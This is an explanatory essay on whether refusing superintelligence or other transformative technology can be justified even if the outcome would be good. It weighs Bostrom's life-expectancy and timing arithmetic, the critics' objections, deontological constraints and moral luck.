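# Whether it can be right to refuse a transformative technology even if the outcome would be good

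## What does it mean to refuse a technology on principle?

A transformative technology is one that would change the conditions of life for nearly everyone and that nobody could easily undo. Nuclear weapons are the usual example from the twentieth century, and human genetic engineering has long been another candidate. The most debated case today is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual task. Most opponents of such technologies fear war, accidents, tyranny or extinction, and would drop their objection if persuaded that none of these would happen. But some people think humanity should leave certain technologies unbuilt even if building them would turn out well. The moral question of whether this view can be justified is easily muddled, because "refuse", "on principle" and "turn out well" can each mean several things.

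The question is less hypothetical than it was a few years ago. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been open for 167 years. The proof was 17 million lines long, written in a language that lets computers check every logical step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, as the Hindustan Times reported in *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. It is still unclear how far this kind of ability extends beyond mathematics. Understanding AI, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, raised the possibility of models that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. But many leading AI companies openly aim to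 build superintelligence within about a decade, according to the preamble of the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, reproduced in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*.

### Principled and contingent refusal

Refusing a technology on principle means declining to build it, or to help build it, for a reason that would still hold if the outcome were good. Contingent refusal means declining because the outcome is likely to be bad, or too risky, and only for as long as that remains true. We can tell the two apart by asking what would remain of the objection if the danger were gone.

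Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer the clearest example of contingent refusal. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration yet seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after some very long delay.

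Bostrom is right, and could have put it more strongly. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another online essay accompanying their book, they call themselves fans of most technology and say that humanity should build superintelligence someday. They oppose building it before anyone knows how to align it, that is, how to make it reliably pursue the aims its makers intend, because they think that would kill everyone. Most of their case for a ban depends on that prediction.

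*Aligned to whom?* advises world leaders to decide first whether to rush ahead, and to leave for later what humanity should do with a superintelligence it could build safely. It adds that a ban does not require agreement even about whether humanity should ever build superintelligence. This seems politically sensible, since people with incompatible reasons can sign the same treaty, but it also means that someone's support for a ban does not show which kind of refusal they hold.

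Objectors often give both principled and contingent reasons. In a comment published in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition on superintelligence*, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating superintelligent machines both "unacceptably dangerous" and immoral. Even Yudkowsky and Soares complain that nobody has asked the sick and dying, or their families, whether they agree to the gamble, and that complaint could still hold if the danger were gone. The distinction between principled and contingent therefore applies to reasons more than to people.

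Whether a refusal is principled is a separate question from whether it is permanent. Someone who thinks a technology will never be safe enough will refuse it forever, but that refusal depends entirely on how dangerous the technology is. Someone who objects that nobody consented has a principled reason, but it lapses once everyone consents. A principled reason also need not be absolute. A person can hold that it still applies when the outcome would be good and accept that something weightier might override it.

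Philosophers of war have drawn the same distinction for much longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pacifism* distinguishes absolute pacifism, on which war and violence are always wrong, from contingent pacifism. According to the philosophy index PhilPapers, contingent pacifists accept that violence could in principle be justified but deny that existing practices can meet the conditions. The legal philosopher Victor Tadros, in *On Pacifism* (2026), counts Martin Luther King as a contingent pacifist and, on one reading, Gandhi as a principled one, and finds both positions hard to defend. Against principled pacifism, he argues that someone who could save millions of people by harming the person about to kill them may surely do so. The problem for contingent pacifism is that real circumstances vary so much that it is hard to be confident none of them will ever call for violence.

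The worry about confidence applies only partly to technology. An opponent of superintelligence has to judge one project, while a contingent pacifist has to judge every future war, although there have been many wars to learn from and no superintelligences. The argument about saving millions also applies imperfectly. In Tadros's example, the person who gets hurt is about to commit mass murder. The people whom a dangerous technology puts at risk have threatened nobody, and it is much less obvious that anyone may endanger them to save millions of others. Refuting principled refusal of a technology would therefore take a separate argument, if it can be refuted at all. Tadros's remark that strong convictions do not release people from their duties does apply to technology. Someone who refuses a technology needs a reason that other people can examine, not just sincere revulsion.

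### What kind of reason could survive a good outcome?

A simple example can introduce the terms moral philosophers use for refusing on principle. Maria would like to borrow her neighbour's car. He is out for the day and she cannot ask him, but she knows where he keeps the keys.

Consequentialism is the view that only the value of outcomes makes acts right or wrong. If taking the car would do more good overall than anything else Maria could do, then she should take it. The neighbour's missing permission matters only through its effects, such as his anger or the loss of trust on the street. A consequentialist therefore seems unable to refuse a technology on principle, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes two complications. First, consequentialists disagree about what makes an outcome good. Some count only pleasure and pain, others add freedom, knowledge,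 friendship or fairness, and a few count respect for rights as part of the outcome itself, so one may call a future good that another considers badly damaged. Second, many consequentialists think that people should often follow simple rules or their moral intuitions because they are so bad at calculating consequences. A consequentialist could adopt "never build superintelligence" as such a rule, which would sound like principled refusal but would still rest on a prediction about outcomes.

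A moral constraint is a rule against a kind of act that holds even when breaking the rule would bring about more good. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, restrict the term to rules that do not stem from special relationships, which excludes a parent's duty to a child. The standard example is a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing one healthy patient and distributing the organs. Nearly everyone thinks the surgeon must not do this, even though it would save more lives. In Maria's case the constraint is against taking other people's things without asking, and it holds even if she would enjoy the drive far more than her neighbour would mind. The most familiar constraints apply to each person's own conduct, so they rule out an act even when it would prevent others from doing more of the same.

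Suppose a child in Maria's house is bleeding badly and no ambulance can come. Hardly anyone thinks she should leave the keys on the hook. Threshold deontology is the view that constraints hold until the good at stake becomes large enough to override them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes some versions with one fixed threshold and others in which the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong. The standard difficulty is where to put the threshold. If torturing an innocent person becomes permissible to save a thousand lives, defenders of the view have to explain why it isn't permissible to save nine hundred.

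The size of the stakes makes this difficulty acute for transformative technology. A machine that ended most disease would save far more people than the thousand or the million in the philosophers' examples. Whether that would justify overriding any constraint depends largely on whether ordinary illness is a disaster to be averted, like those in the examples, or a cure is an added benefit. Bostrom, who likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, would presumably say that illness is a disaster to be averted.

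Double effect is the doctrine that a person may allow a foreseen harm as a side effect, but may not intend it as a means or an end, and needs a proportionate reason even for allowing it. Maria drives the child to hospital knowing that her neighbour will come home to no car and miss a job interview. Had she taken the car so that he would miss the interview and her brother would get the job, his loss would have been the same, but it would have been her means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* has the medical version: a doctor who gives a dying patient morphine to relieve pain while foreseeing an earlier death, in contrast with a doctor who gives the same dose in order to kill. (Pain relief with opioids does not in fact tend to hasten death, according to the same entry, so the case works better as an illustration than as medicine.)

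Under the doctrine of double effect, good intentions alone do not justify causing harm. The harm must also be in proportion to the benefit, so a doctor may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of a drug. On plausible versions of the doctrine, people must also keep harmful side effects as small as they can. Builders who aim at cures and only foresee some chance of catastrophe would not break the rule against intending harm, but they would still have to show that the danger was in proportion to the benefit and that they had done what they could to reduce it.

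### Three senses of "the outcome would be good"

People who say they would refuse "even if the outcome would be good" may have quite different situations in mind.

People who say it can be right to refuse a technology even if the outcome would be good may mean that everyone knows in advance that the outcome will be good. Nobody is ever in this position with a new technology, but imagining it is useful because it removes risk and leaves only the question of whether anything other than the result could make building the technology wrong.

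They may mean that the builders expect it to be good. The issue is then what risks the builders may take, with whose lives, and on whose estimate of the odds. The word "expect" can mislead here, because in decision theory an expected value is an average weighted by probability. Let *p* be the chance of success, *G* the value of success and *L* the loss if the project fails. The expected value is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive whenever *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the value of success is nine times the loss from failure, any chance of success above one in ten is enough. A project can therefore have a good expected outcome in the technical sense and still very probably end in disaster.

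Or they may mean that the outcome turns out to have been good. The builders took a chance, it worked, and people later wonder whether the decision was right. The encyclopedia's entry on consequentialism gives two relevant cases. Alice buys a bus ticket home for a runaway teenager, who dies when the bus has a freak accident. If actual results decide what is right, Alice acted wrongly, though some utilitarians add that she deserves no blame. Carol notices that some meat is rotten and feeds it to her children anyway, hoping it won't make them ill. In the original story it does. If it hadn't, Carol would have done nothing wrong if only actual results count, but she would still have acted wrongly if foreseeable results count.

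Carol's case matters for classifying refusals. A consequentialist who judges acts by their foreseeable results can condemn a gamble for its bad odds even if it paid off. That objection is still contingent on the odds. A principled objection would be that nobody may stake other people's lives in this way, however good the bet.

### Who refuses, and what they refuse

An individual engineer, a profession, a religious community, a state, or in theory all of humanity can refuse a technology. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, the blogger natezsharpe collects precedents at several of these levels. In 1975 biologists who had paused certain experiments with recombinant DNA met at Asilomar in California to write safety guidelines. The United States unilaterally gave up its offensive biological weapons programme, which helped establish the international convention against such weapons. Many countries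 outlawed human cloning. Most of these look like contingent refusals, and the biologists' pause certainly was. The cloning bans come closer to principled refusals, since natezsharpe attributes them largely to moral revulsion, though fear of bad results also played a part.

The effects of refusal depend on who refuses. An engineer who resigns changes who builds the technology, and perhaps how soon, but probably not whether it exists. A state that refuses decides for citizens who disagree, including sick people who wanted a cure the technology could provide, and may fall behind other states. The technology would be certain to stay unbuilt only if all of humanity refused, and then nobody could have its benefits.

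Refusing to use a technology is also different from refusing to help build it or refusing to permit it. Pacifists' refusals vary in a similar way, since many will not serve in the army and some also withhold taxes. Someone might decline to work on the machine and later accept the medicine it discovers without contradiction, though it may look like hypocrisy. Refusing permission is the hardest of these to justify, because it means stopping other people, often by force of law. A reason not to do something oneself may not justify stopping others. The encyclopedia's entry on deontology describes agent-centred theories on which one person's obligation does not necessarily give anyone else a reason to support it, let alone to submit to it.

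The usual alternative to refusal is engagement, which means taking part in building or shaping a technology to make it better. Examples include an engineer who joins a project to make it safer and a government that funds the work in exchange for control over how it proceeds.

### A test case

Suppose a team can build a machine that would end most disease and run public affairs better than people have. Three facts about the case can vary.

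One consideration is how certain the good result is. If it is completely certain, nobody can accuse the team of gambling, but if there is a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies, that risk is the main issue. The cases in between are difficult for people who believe in moral constraints, who have only recently begun to work out how constraints apply when nobody knows whether an act will break one. The encyclopedia's example is a scenic drive that slightly raises the chance of missing a promised lunch. If any chance of breaking a promise made the drive wrong, most ordinary trips would be wrong too. Constraints must therefore allow some risk, but it is unclear how much.

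Another question is whether the team asked anyone else. It might have asked nobody, won a vote, or got every living person to agree. Unanimous agreement is impossible in practice, but imagining it shows whether an objection was really about consent.

If a rival would build the machine anyway, the team's refusal may not prevent any harm, and a more careless rival might make things worse. A consequentialist could find this decisive. Someone who thinks a constraint forbids building will reply that the rival is responsible for its own conduct, which can sound like either integrity or a preoccupation with one's own innocence.

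If the good result is certain, everyone agrees to it, and no rival is adding pressure to move quickly, anyone who still refuses must object to something in the outcome itself, most obviously that people would no longer govern themselves. If the result is instead a gamble and nobody has been consulted, again with no rival, almost everyone would refuse, and it becomes very hard to tell which of their reasons explains the refusal.

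## How strong is the case that a good outcome justifies building?

Refusing to build a technology that would turn out well deprives people of the good it would have done them. With superintelligence, that good could include many more years of life. In his paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom tries to quantify this loss. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only benefits and harms to people alive today. He argues that this view favours building fairly soon, even if the danger is severe and failure could kill everyone alive today.

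### Russian roulette or surgery?

Some critics compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that a roulette player can stay safe by putting the gun down, while humanity has no such option. He compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that builds up over time. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, it brings many more years in better health. Whether to operate, and when, depends on the patient's tolerance for risk and on whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

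The disease in this analogy is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. Bostrom replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that everyone also dies if nobody builds superintelligence. He thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure all diseases, regrow neurons lost to Alzheimer's and restore old people to youthful health. It could also help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons.

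Bostrom is right that a fair comparison has to include the dangers of not building. But the heart patient in his analogy has months to live, whereas the average person in his calculations has 40 years. Someone with 40 years left would probably put the operation off while surgeons kept improving. A failed operation also kills only the patient, who agreed to it. A failed launch would also kill other people, including children and everyone who had refused the risk.

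### How much risk would be worth taking?

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Let *x* be the probability that launching kills everyone. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 more years to live on average (roughly world life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age, a little over 30). Bostrom supposes that if the launch succeeds, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant risk, people would live for about 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400.

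Launching therefore raises average life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 1/35, so *x* must be below 34/35, or about 97%.

Discussing the paper on the online forum LessWrong, Bostrom said that he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration. But even if superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and launching would lengthen lives on average at any risk below one in three.

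The general formula also allows for life getting better. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and *m*₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life in each case. At a constant yearly risk *m*, people live for 1/*m* more years on average. Their quality-adjusted life expectancy is then *q*₀/*m*₀ without superintelligence and (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ with it, so launching raises it if

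*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years but made life twice as good, the limit would be 67%. If it made life ten times as good, the limit would be 93%.

Bostrom's arithmetic is correct, so anyone who thinks that a 10% risk of extinction would shorten the average person's life has to dispute the inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept his formula and still oppose launching, because they think the risk is higher than 97%. They argue that people who rush to get AI's benefits will get none of them and will end up worse off. The formula is a bigger challenge to people who put the risk at 10 or 20% and want a ban anyway, because they need a reason other than the life expectancy of people alive today.

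One such reason is that a gamble that lengthens life on average may still be a bad one. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them immediately on tails, and that many would refuse even with $10,000 added. His more elaborate models account for this by giving each extra year of life less value than the one before.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

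Those later models also let the builders wait. While they wait, safety research reduces the risk, but people go on dying. Rearranging the solution to Bostrom's simplest timing model shows that the best moment to launch comes when the risk of killing everyone has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. If the risk shrinks by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19%. Builders who start with a 20% risk should then wait about eight months, and builders who start with a 50% risk should wait about nine years. Either way they would launch with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, because by then a further delay would cost more years of life through ordinary deaths than it saved through greater safety.

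These waits are probably too short even for someone who cares only about people alive today. To give people 40 more years on average, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of them die every year. But the actual rate is less than 1% (62 million deaths a year among some 8 billion people), because most people alive now will die decades from now. The assumption therefore exaggerates how many people would miss out because of a short delay. With a death rate of 1% a year in the same formula, the eight-month wait grows to more than eight years, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 8%.

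Other assumptions matter just as much. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work reduces it by only 1% a year. In the simplest timing model, the best policy is to launch at once. If people care 3% less about each successive year of their future, the best policy is to wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again, but adding a typical degree of risk aversion makes the best wait about four years. Bostrom's advice not to fixate on the specific numbers seems wise.

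Bostrom puts more trust in a general pattern. Until artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) exists, safety researchers can study only its predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the real system and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fairly rapid progress, then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. A pause would therefore achieve most just after builders have the system and before they deploy it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, builders should speed up AGI development and then pause for some months or a few years once they have the system.

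Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. Work could move to less scrupulous developers, or governments could exempt their armed forces. Computer hardware could keep improving, so that progress would be explosive when the pause ended. A contingent refusal, intended as a temporary pause, could also become permanent without anyone having decided that it should. People could keep postponing its end, as a person who has resolved to swim may keep putting off getting into the cold water. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group will have its own reasons to wait a few more decades.

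### What about future generations?

Bostrom's models leave out everyone not yet born, though he used to be best known for arguing that these people matter enormously. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he considered how many people could live if humanity spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would prevent more than ten trillion potential lives.

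Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although this argument seems to favor extreme haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of what they could support, while extinction wastes all of it. Since one percent of a billion years is ten million years, he concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By existential risk he meant the risk that something will wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. On this reasoning, launching superintelligence at a 19% risk would be absurd if another century of work could bring the risk down to 18%.

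The two papers are consistent. The earlier paper said that someone with a person-affecting view should put more emphasis on speed, because people alive today will benefit only if the technology arrives before they die. The 2026 paper works out how much more emphasis. The papers differ in whether they give weight to future people getting to exist at all.

Giving future people even modest weight makes the best delay before launch much longer. A commenter on Bostrom's paper considered a 20% risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, and supposed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. The best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy would still be about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6%.

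None of this supports refusing superintelligence forever. Bostrom's argument about future generations greatly helps the case for delay, but it is a serious objection to refusing even a safe superintelligence. If humanity needs superintelligence to reach the vast future he described in 2003, then permanently renouncing it would be an existential catastrophe by his definition.

### Preferences, distribution and a charge of mass killing

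Bostrom's critics mostly accept his arithmetic but object to its inputs. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom for measuring how long and how well people would live instead of asking what they want, and for saying nothing about their consent. Häggström guesses that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but it is hard to believe many people would accept a 95% risk.

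Jan Kulveit made a related objection on LessWrong. People want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand, but counting years of life leaves all of this out. Bostrom replied that caring about one's children is a reason to launch later, but caring about one's parents is a reason to launch earlier, and that AI could explain the world to people better than anyone does now. He said less about the wish that the world not end, which he thought belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk that he might never write. This leaves a large gap, because someone who wants humanity to continue would lose more in an extinction than their own remaining years.

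Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, called the person-affecting view sociopathic as a basis for public decisions. He argued that earlier generations following it would have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. Habryka agreed, but pointed out that giving future people less weight is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Habryka's argument is stronger, but it does not refute the calculation, which Bostrom presents as only one component of a sensible view.

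Häggström suspects that this modesty is tactical, letting Bostrom publish an argument for haste and then answer any objection by saying that he was only exploring what one moral view implies. The charge is partly fair. Bostrom states his assumptions at the start and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, but he also says, without qualification, that superintelligence should be compared to surgery and not Russian roulette.

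The calculation also takes little account of who would benefit. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait, and that a policy that gave priority to the worst off would move faster. But he assumes that everyone who survives gets the longer life. One LessWrong commenter asked what would follow if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires did. Average life expectancy would then rise by a few hours, and the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97% to roughly one in 80,000. Another commenter objected that death is not the worst possible outcome, because a superintelligence that obeyed a few powerful people might let them keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

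The most serious objection is to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk of universal death could be understood more generally as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A commenter concluded that if it is worth taking a 97% chance that everyone dies for the sake of 1,400-year lives, then it is also worth killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can have such lives. Almost everyone would find the second deal monstrous. Yet it seems better than the first for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because the survivors could have descendants.

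Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when average life expectancy would rise, not what would be acceptable. He added that the deals might differ morally even if their results were equally good. A lottery for deaths leaves some people with nothing and others with centuries, which many people think is unfair even if everyone had the same chance. Killing a random part of the population may also differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue.

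Anyone who gives this last reply concedes a lot, because they are appealing to something other than results. The reply also works better for a legislator than for a company building AI. A legislator who declines to ban AI may be allowing progress to continue. But if a company switches on a machine with a 97% chance of killing everyone and people die as a result, the company will have killed them. Someone who refused to build the machine would instead have let people die of old age.

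Bostrom's formula gives a year of life lost through being killed the same weight as a year gained through medicine. Suppose the lost year counts *w* times as much instead. A successful launch gives each person 1,360 extra years and a failed one takes away 40, so launching is worthwhile if (1 − *x*) × 1,360 > *x* × 40 × *w*, where *x* is the chance of failure. That means *x* must be below 34/(34 + *w*). If killing counts ten times as much, the limit is still 77%, and if it counts a hundred times as much, the limit is about 25%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, these limits fall to about 5% and 0.5%. So someone can take killing far more seriously than Bostrom does and still accept terrible risks if the gain is large enough. Ruling out the gamble altogether requires a moral constraint, such as the ban on staking humanity's existence that the philosopher Hans Jonas defended.

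### If the risk were zero

Now suppose everyone knows that superintelligence will work as intended and harm nobody. Bostrom's condition then holds if superintelligence makes lives longer or better by any amount, so it no longer matters whether the right figure is 1,400 years or 41. The objections about extinction and future generations disappear, and future generations now have something to gain from building. The remaining objections concern consent, who gets the benefits, and whether people would want to live in such a world.

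Anyone who still refuses has to justify allowing up to 62 million deaths a year. Superintelligence would not prevent all of them, since even people who never aged would die in accidents, and everyone it saved would die eventually. But a child who died of leukaemia would lose most of a very long life if the technology were refused. Refusal would also mainly harm people who are already old, ill or poor, while those who decided to refuse might well be none of these. Some people have no wish to live for centuries, but this does little to justify refusal, because they could decline the treatment without stopping others from choosing it.

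The benefits may not be so great. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) examines the claim that we should accept more climate change in the short term to build a superintelligence that would then solve the problem. It finds too little reason to believe that we are close to building such a system. AI's more recent successes in mathematics weaken this doubt, but medical advances, unlike proofs, have to be tested on patients. Bostrom himself expects that those from systems just short of AGI would need extensive trials and then more time to reach most of the world. These doubts suggest that refusing would mean giving up less in practice, but they don't justify refusing if the benefits were certain.

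### Is refusing to build the same as killing?

A refuser can reply that not building superintelligence lets people die of disease but doesn't kill them. Most people see a great moral difference between killing and letting die. They think a surgeon may not kill one healthy person to save five dying patients with the organs, which would make little sense if letting five people die were as bad as killing five.

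Commenters on Bostrom's paper argued about this point. One wrote that pausing AI would do grave harm to billions of people by delaying medical progress. Another replied that delayed progress is only a forgone benefit, since people with cancer can sue the factory whose chemicals caused it but can't sue a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. The first commenter then imagined someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head. That person surely harms the patient, and a government that forces companies to stop developing cures seems to do the same.

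Both comparisons are sound, but they fit different kinds of refusal. An engineer who won't work on superintelligence is like the scientist who retires. A government that bans it is more like the person with the gun, because it stops someone else who was willing to help. But the surgeon has a working treatment and a patient on the table, whereas nobody has an obvious right to a cure that does not exist yet. The second commenter similarly argued that forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist and not the patients whom later discoveries would have helped. That seems reasonable when nobody knows what the scientist would have discovered, but much less convincing when everyone knows that the cure would arrive and roughly how many people will die without it.

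Governments sometimes have good reason to stop a rescue. Police may stop an ambulance from driving through a crowd, even if the patient inside will die as a result. But if superintelligence carries no risk, banning it protects no bystanders, so a government needs some other justification for the ban.

The engineer has an easier case to make, though not a complete one. Letting someone die can be very wrong, as it is when a strong swimmer watches a child drown because the water is cold. The distinction between killing and letting die explains why people may refuse to save lives when the only way to save them is to do something wrong, but it does not show that building superintelligence is wrong. The surgeon can tell the families of the five patients that saving the five would have meant killing someone. The engineer also needs a reason beyond having only let people die, perhaps that building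 would wrong people who never agreed to it or would destroy something that longer lives cannot replace.

### Could narrower tools do the job?

The other reply is that people don't have to choose between superintelligence and the present death rate. One LessWrong commenter called that choice a false dichotomy and argued that AI could bring very large benefits without being autonomous or fully general. Others suggested research on ageing, or cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Another commenter complained that Bostrom modelled the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimated the chance that ordinary medicine would greatly extend lives in the next 20 to 40 years.

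That complaint seems right, because so much in Bostrom's argument depends on the answer. Bostrom writes that if we became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence. Most people alive today could expect to survive the wait, and their risk of dying during it would be no higher than over a wait of less than ten years at current rates. In reply to critics, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to go more slowly, but said that such progress has been slow so far and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He thinks cryonics faces formidable social obstacles, since very few people have signed up even though existing methods may already work.

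Narrower tools would give people time to make a risky superintelligence safer, but if superintelligence carried no risk, they would only reduce the harm of refusing it. If they could prevent half of the deaths that superintelligence would prevent, the refuser would have to justify up to 31 million deaths a year instead of 62 million. If they could prevent nine tenths, about 6 million a year would remain, plus everyone who died because the narrower tools took longer to arrive. Bostrom thinks that even if people stopped dying altogether, it could still be best to launch superintelligence eventually, because life afterwards might be so much better.

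Nobody knows what narrower tools could achieve. A system able to work out how to stop ageing might need to read the scientific literature, plan years of experiments and direct laboratories, and it is unclear how narrow it would be. The commenter who complained of a false dichotomy also worried that AI could spread the means of mass destruction so widely that only a superintelligence could contain them.

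Still, this reply can help some refusers a lot. A machine that ended most disease and also ran public affairs would provide two things that people could perhaps get separately. Someone who objects to machines governing people has no reason to object to a tool that finds drugs and leaves every political decision to humans. If such a tool would work nearly as well in medicine, that person could refuse superintelligence and give up mainly the better government. If it would not, they would have to say how many deaths a year they would accept to keep self-government.

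## If the gamble pays off, was it right to take it?

Two islands, each with 100,000 people, suffer from the same deadly disease. On each island, a team of biologists has engineered a microbe that would wipe out the disease and save 50,000 lives over the coming decades. Both teams know there is a one in ten chance that the microbe will mutate after its release and kill everyone on the island. They have read the same studies and taken the same precautions, and they release the microbe on the same day. It works on the northern island, but on the southern island it mutates and kills everyone.

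The northern team saved 50,000 people and the southern team killed 100,000, but the teams seem to differ only in these results, which neither could have known when deciding. The expected gain from each release was 0.9 × 50,000 − 0.1 × 100,000 = 35,000 lives, so a consequentialist who judges by foreseeable results could approve of both teams. Someone who thinks that nobody may impose a one-in-ten risk of death on a whole population would condemn both.

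Even so, most people would honour the northern team and remember the southern one with horror. Philosophers call this moral luck, where praise and blame seem to depend on results the agent did not control. The term comes from two papers, both called *Moral Luck*, that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel wrote for a 1976 symposium.

### Gauguin and the running bath

Williams imagines a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to go to Tahiti, where he hopes to become a great artist. Williams argues that only success could justify this choice, and since the painter can't know beforehand whether he has the talent, he has to wait to find out whether he was justified. Not every failure would count against him in the same way. If an injury on the voyage stopped him from ever painting again, his project would fail, but this would not show that he was wrong about his talent.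 If he reached Tahiti and turned out to be a mediocre painter, he would have been wrong about the talent for which he left his family.

Similarly, engineers who switch on a dangerous machine are betting on their understanding of how it works. If the machine works safely because their theory was correct, the success partly vindicates their judgement. If their theory was wrong and an unrelated fault made the machine harmless, they were merely lucky, and should be almost as shaken as if everything had gone badly.

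Williams also argues, most importantly for technology, that success may not justify a choice to everyone it affected. Great paintings may let Gauguin look back on his choice without regret, but they don't necessarily give him anything to say to his wife and children, who may still justly reproach him. The northern islanders' position is somewhat different because they lost nothing, while Gauguin's family lost a husband and father. Philosophers disagree about whether a risk that never materialises wrongs the people exposed to it. But an islander who learned years later what the team had put at risk could reasonably be angry, even if the islander was unharmed.

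Nagel worries that ordinary moral judgement seems inconsistent. Most people accept that nobody deserves blame for what they couldn't control. Yet they blame a drunk driver who swerves onto the pavement far more if he kills a pedestrian than if the pavement is empty. A parent rushing upstairs after leaving the baby in a running bath knows that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned, but have only been careless if it hasn't. Nagel finds the same pattern in political gambles. If the American Revolution had failed with great bloodshed and led to harsher repression, its leaders would have had to blame themselves for what they had helped to bring on their compatriots.

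Nagel leaves open whether luck ought to count. He thinks that the principle that people can be judged only for what they control and the judgements that conflict with it are both too deeply rooted to give up. Applied strictly, the principle would leave very little to judge anyone for, since people don't control their temperament or the situations they face.

### Does success change what was permissible?

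A good reply is that success changes how people feel about an act, and perhaps how much the agent should regret it, but not whether it was permissible. The parent should not have left the baby in the bath, and that was true before anyone knew whether the baby was safe. Adam Smith, whom Nagel cites, observed in 1759 that everybody agrees with this in the abstract but hardly anybody feels it in particular cases.

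Later philosophers have tried to explain why our feelings about such cases are mistaken. Norvin Richards suggests in *Luck and Desert* (1986) that harmful results often give us evidence of how careless someone was. This can't be a reason to think worse of the southern team, because the example stipulates that both teams were equally careful. Michael Zimmerman, in *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002), distinguishes how much a person is to blame from how many things they are to blame for. On his view, the southern team may be to blame for 100,000 deaths and the northern team for none, but if either is blameworthy, both are equally blameworthy.

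Consequentialists who judge acts by their actual results can still say that the northern team did the right thing, but in that sense so did a drunk driver whose detour happened to save a stranded hiker. People need to know what is permissible when they are deciding, before they know the result.

Success can still count as evidence about the odds. Suppose outsiders thought beforehand that the true risk was equally likely to be 10%, as the team said, or 50%, as its critics said. After one success, they should raise their confidence in the team's figure from 50% to about 64%. That makes the figure more credible but falls far short of vindicating it. If the catastrophe is extinction, people can judge the gamble only if it succeeds, because failure would leave no one to judge it.

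Treating a success as a precedent is especially dangerous. A civilisation that took ten separate gambles, each with a 10% chance of extinction, would have about a 35% chance of surviving them all (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). After each success, its members could cite their unbroken record as a reason to gamble again.

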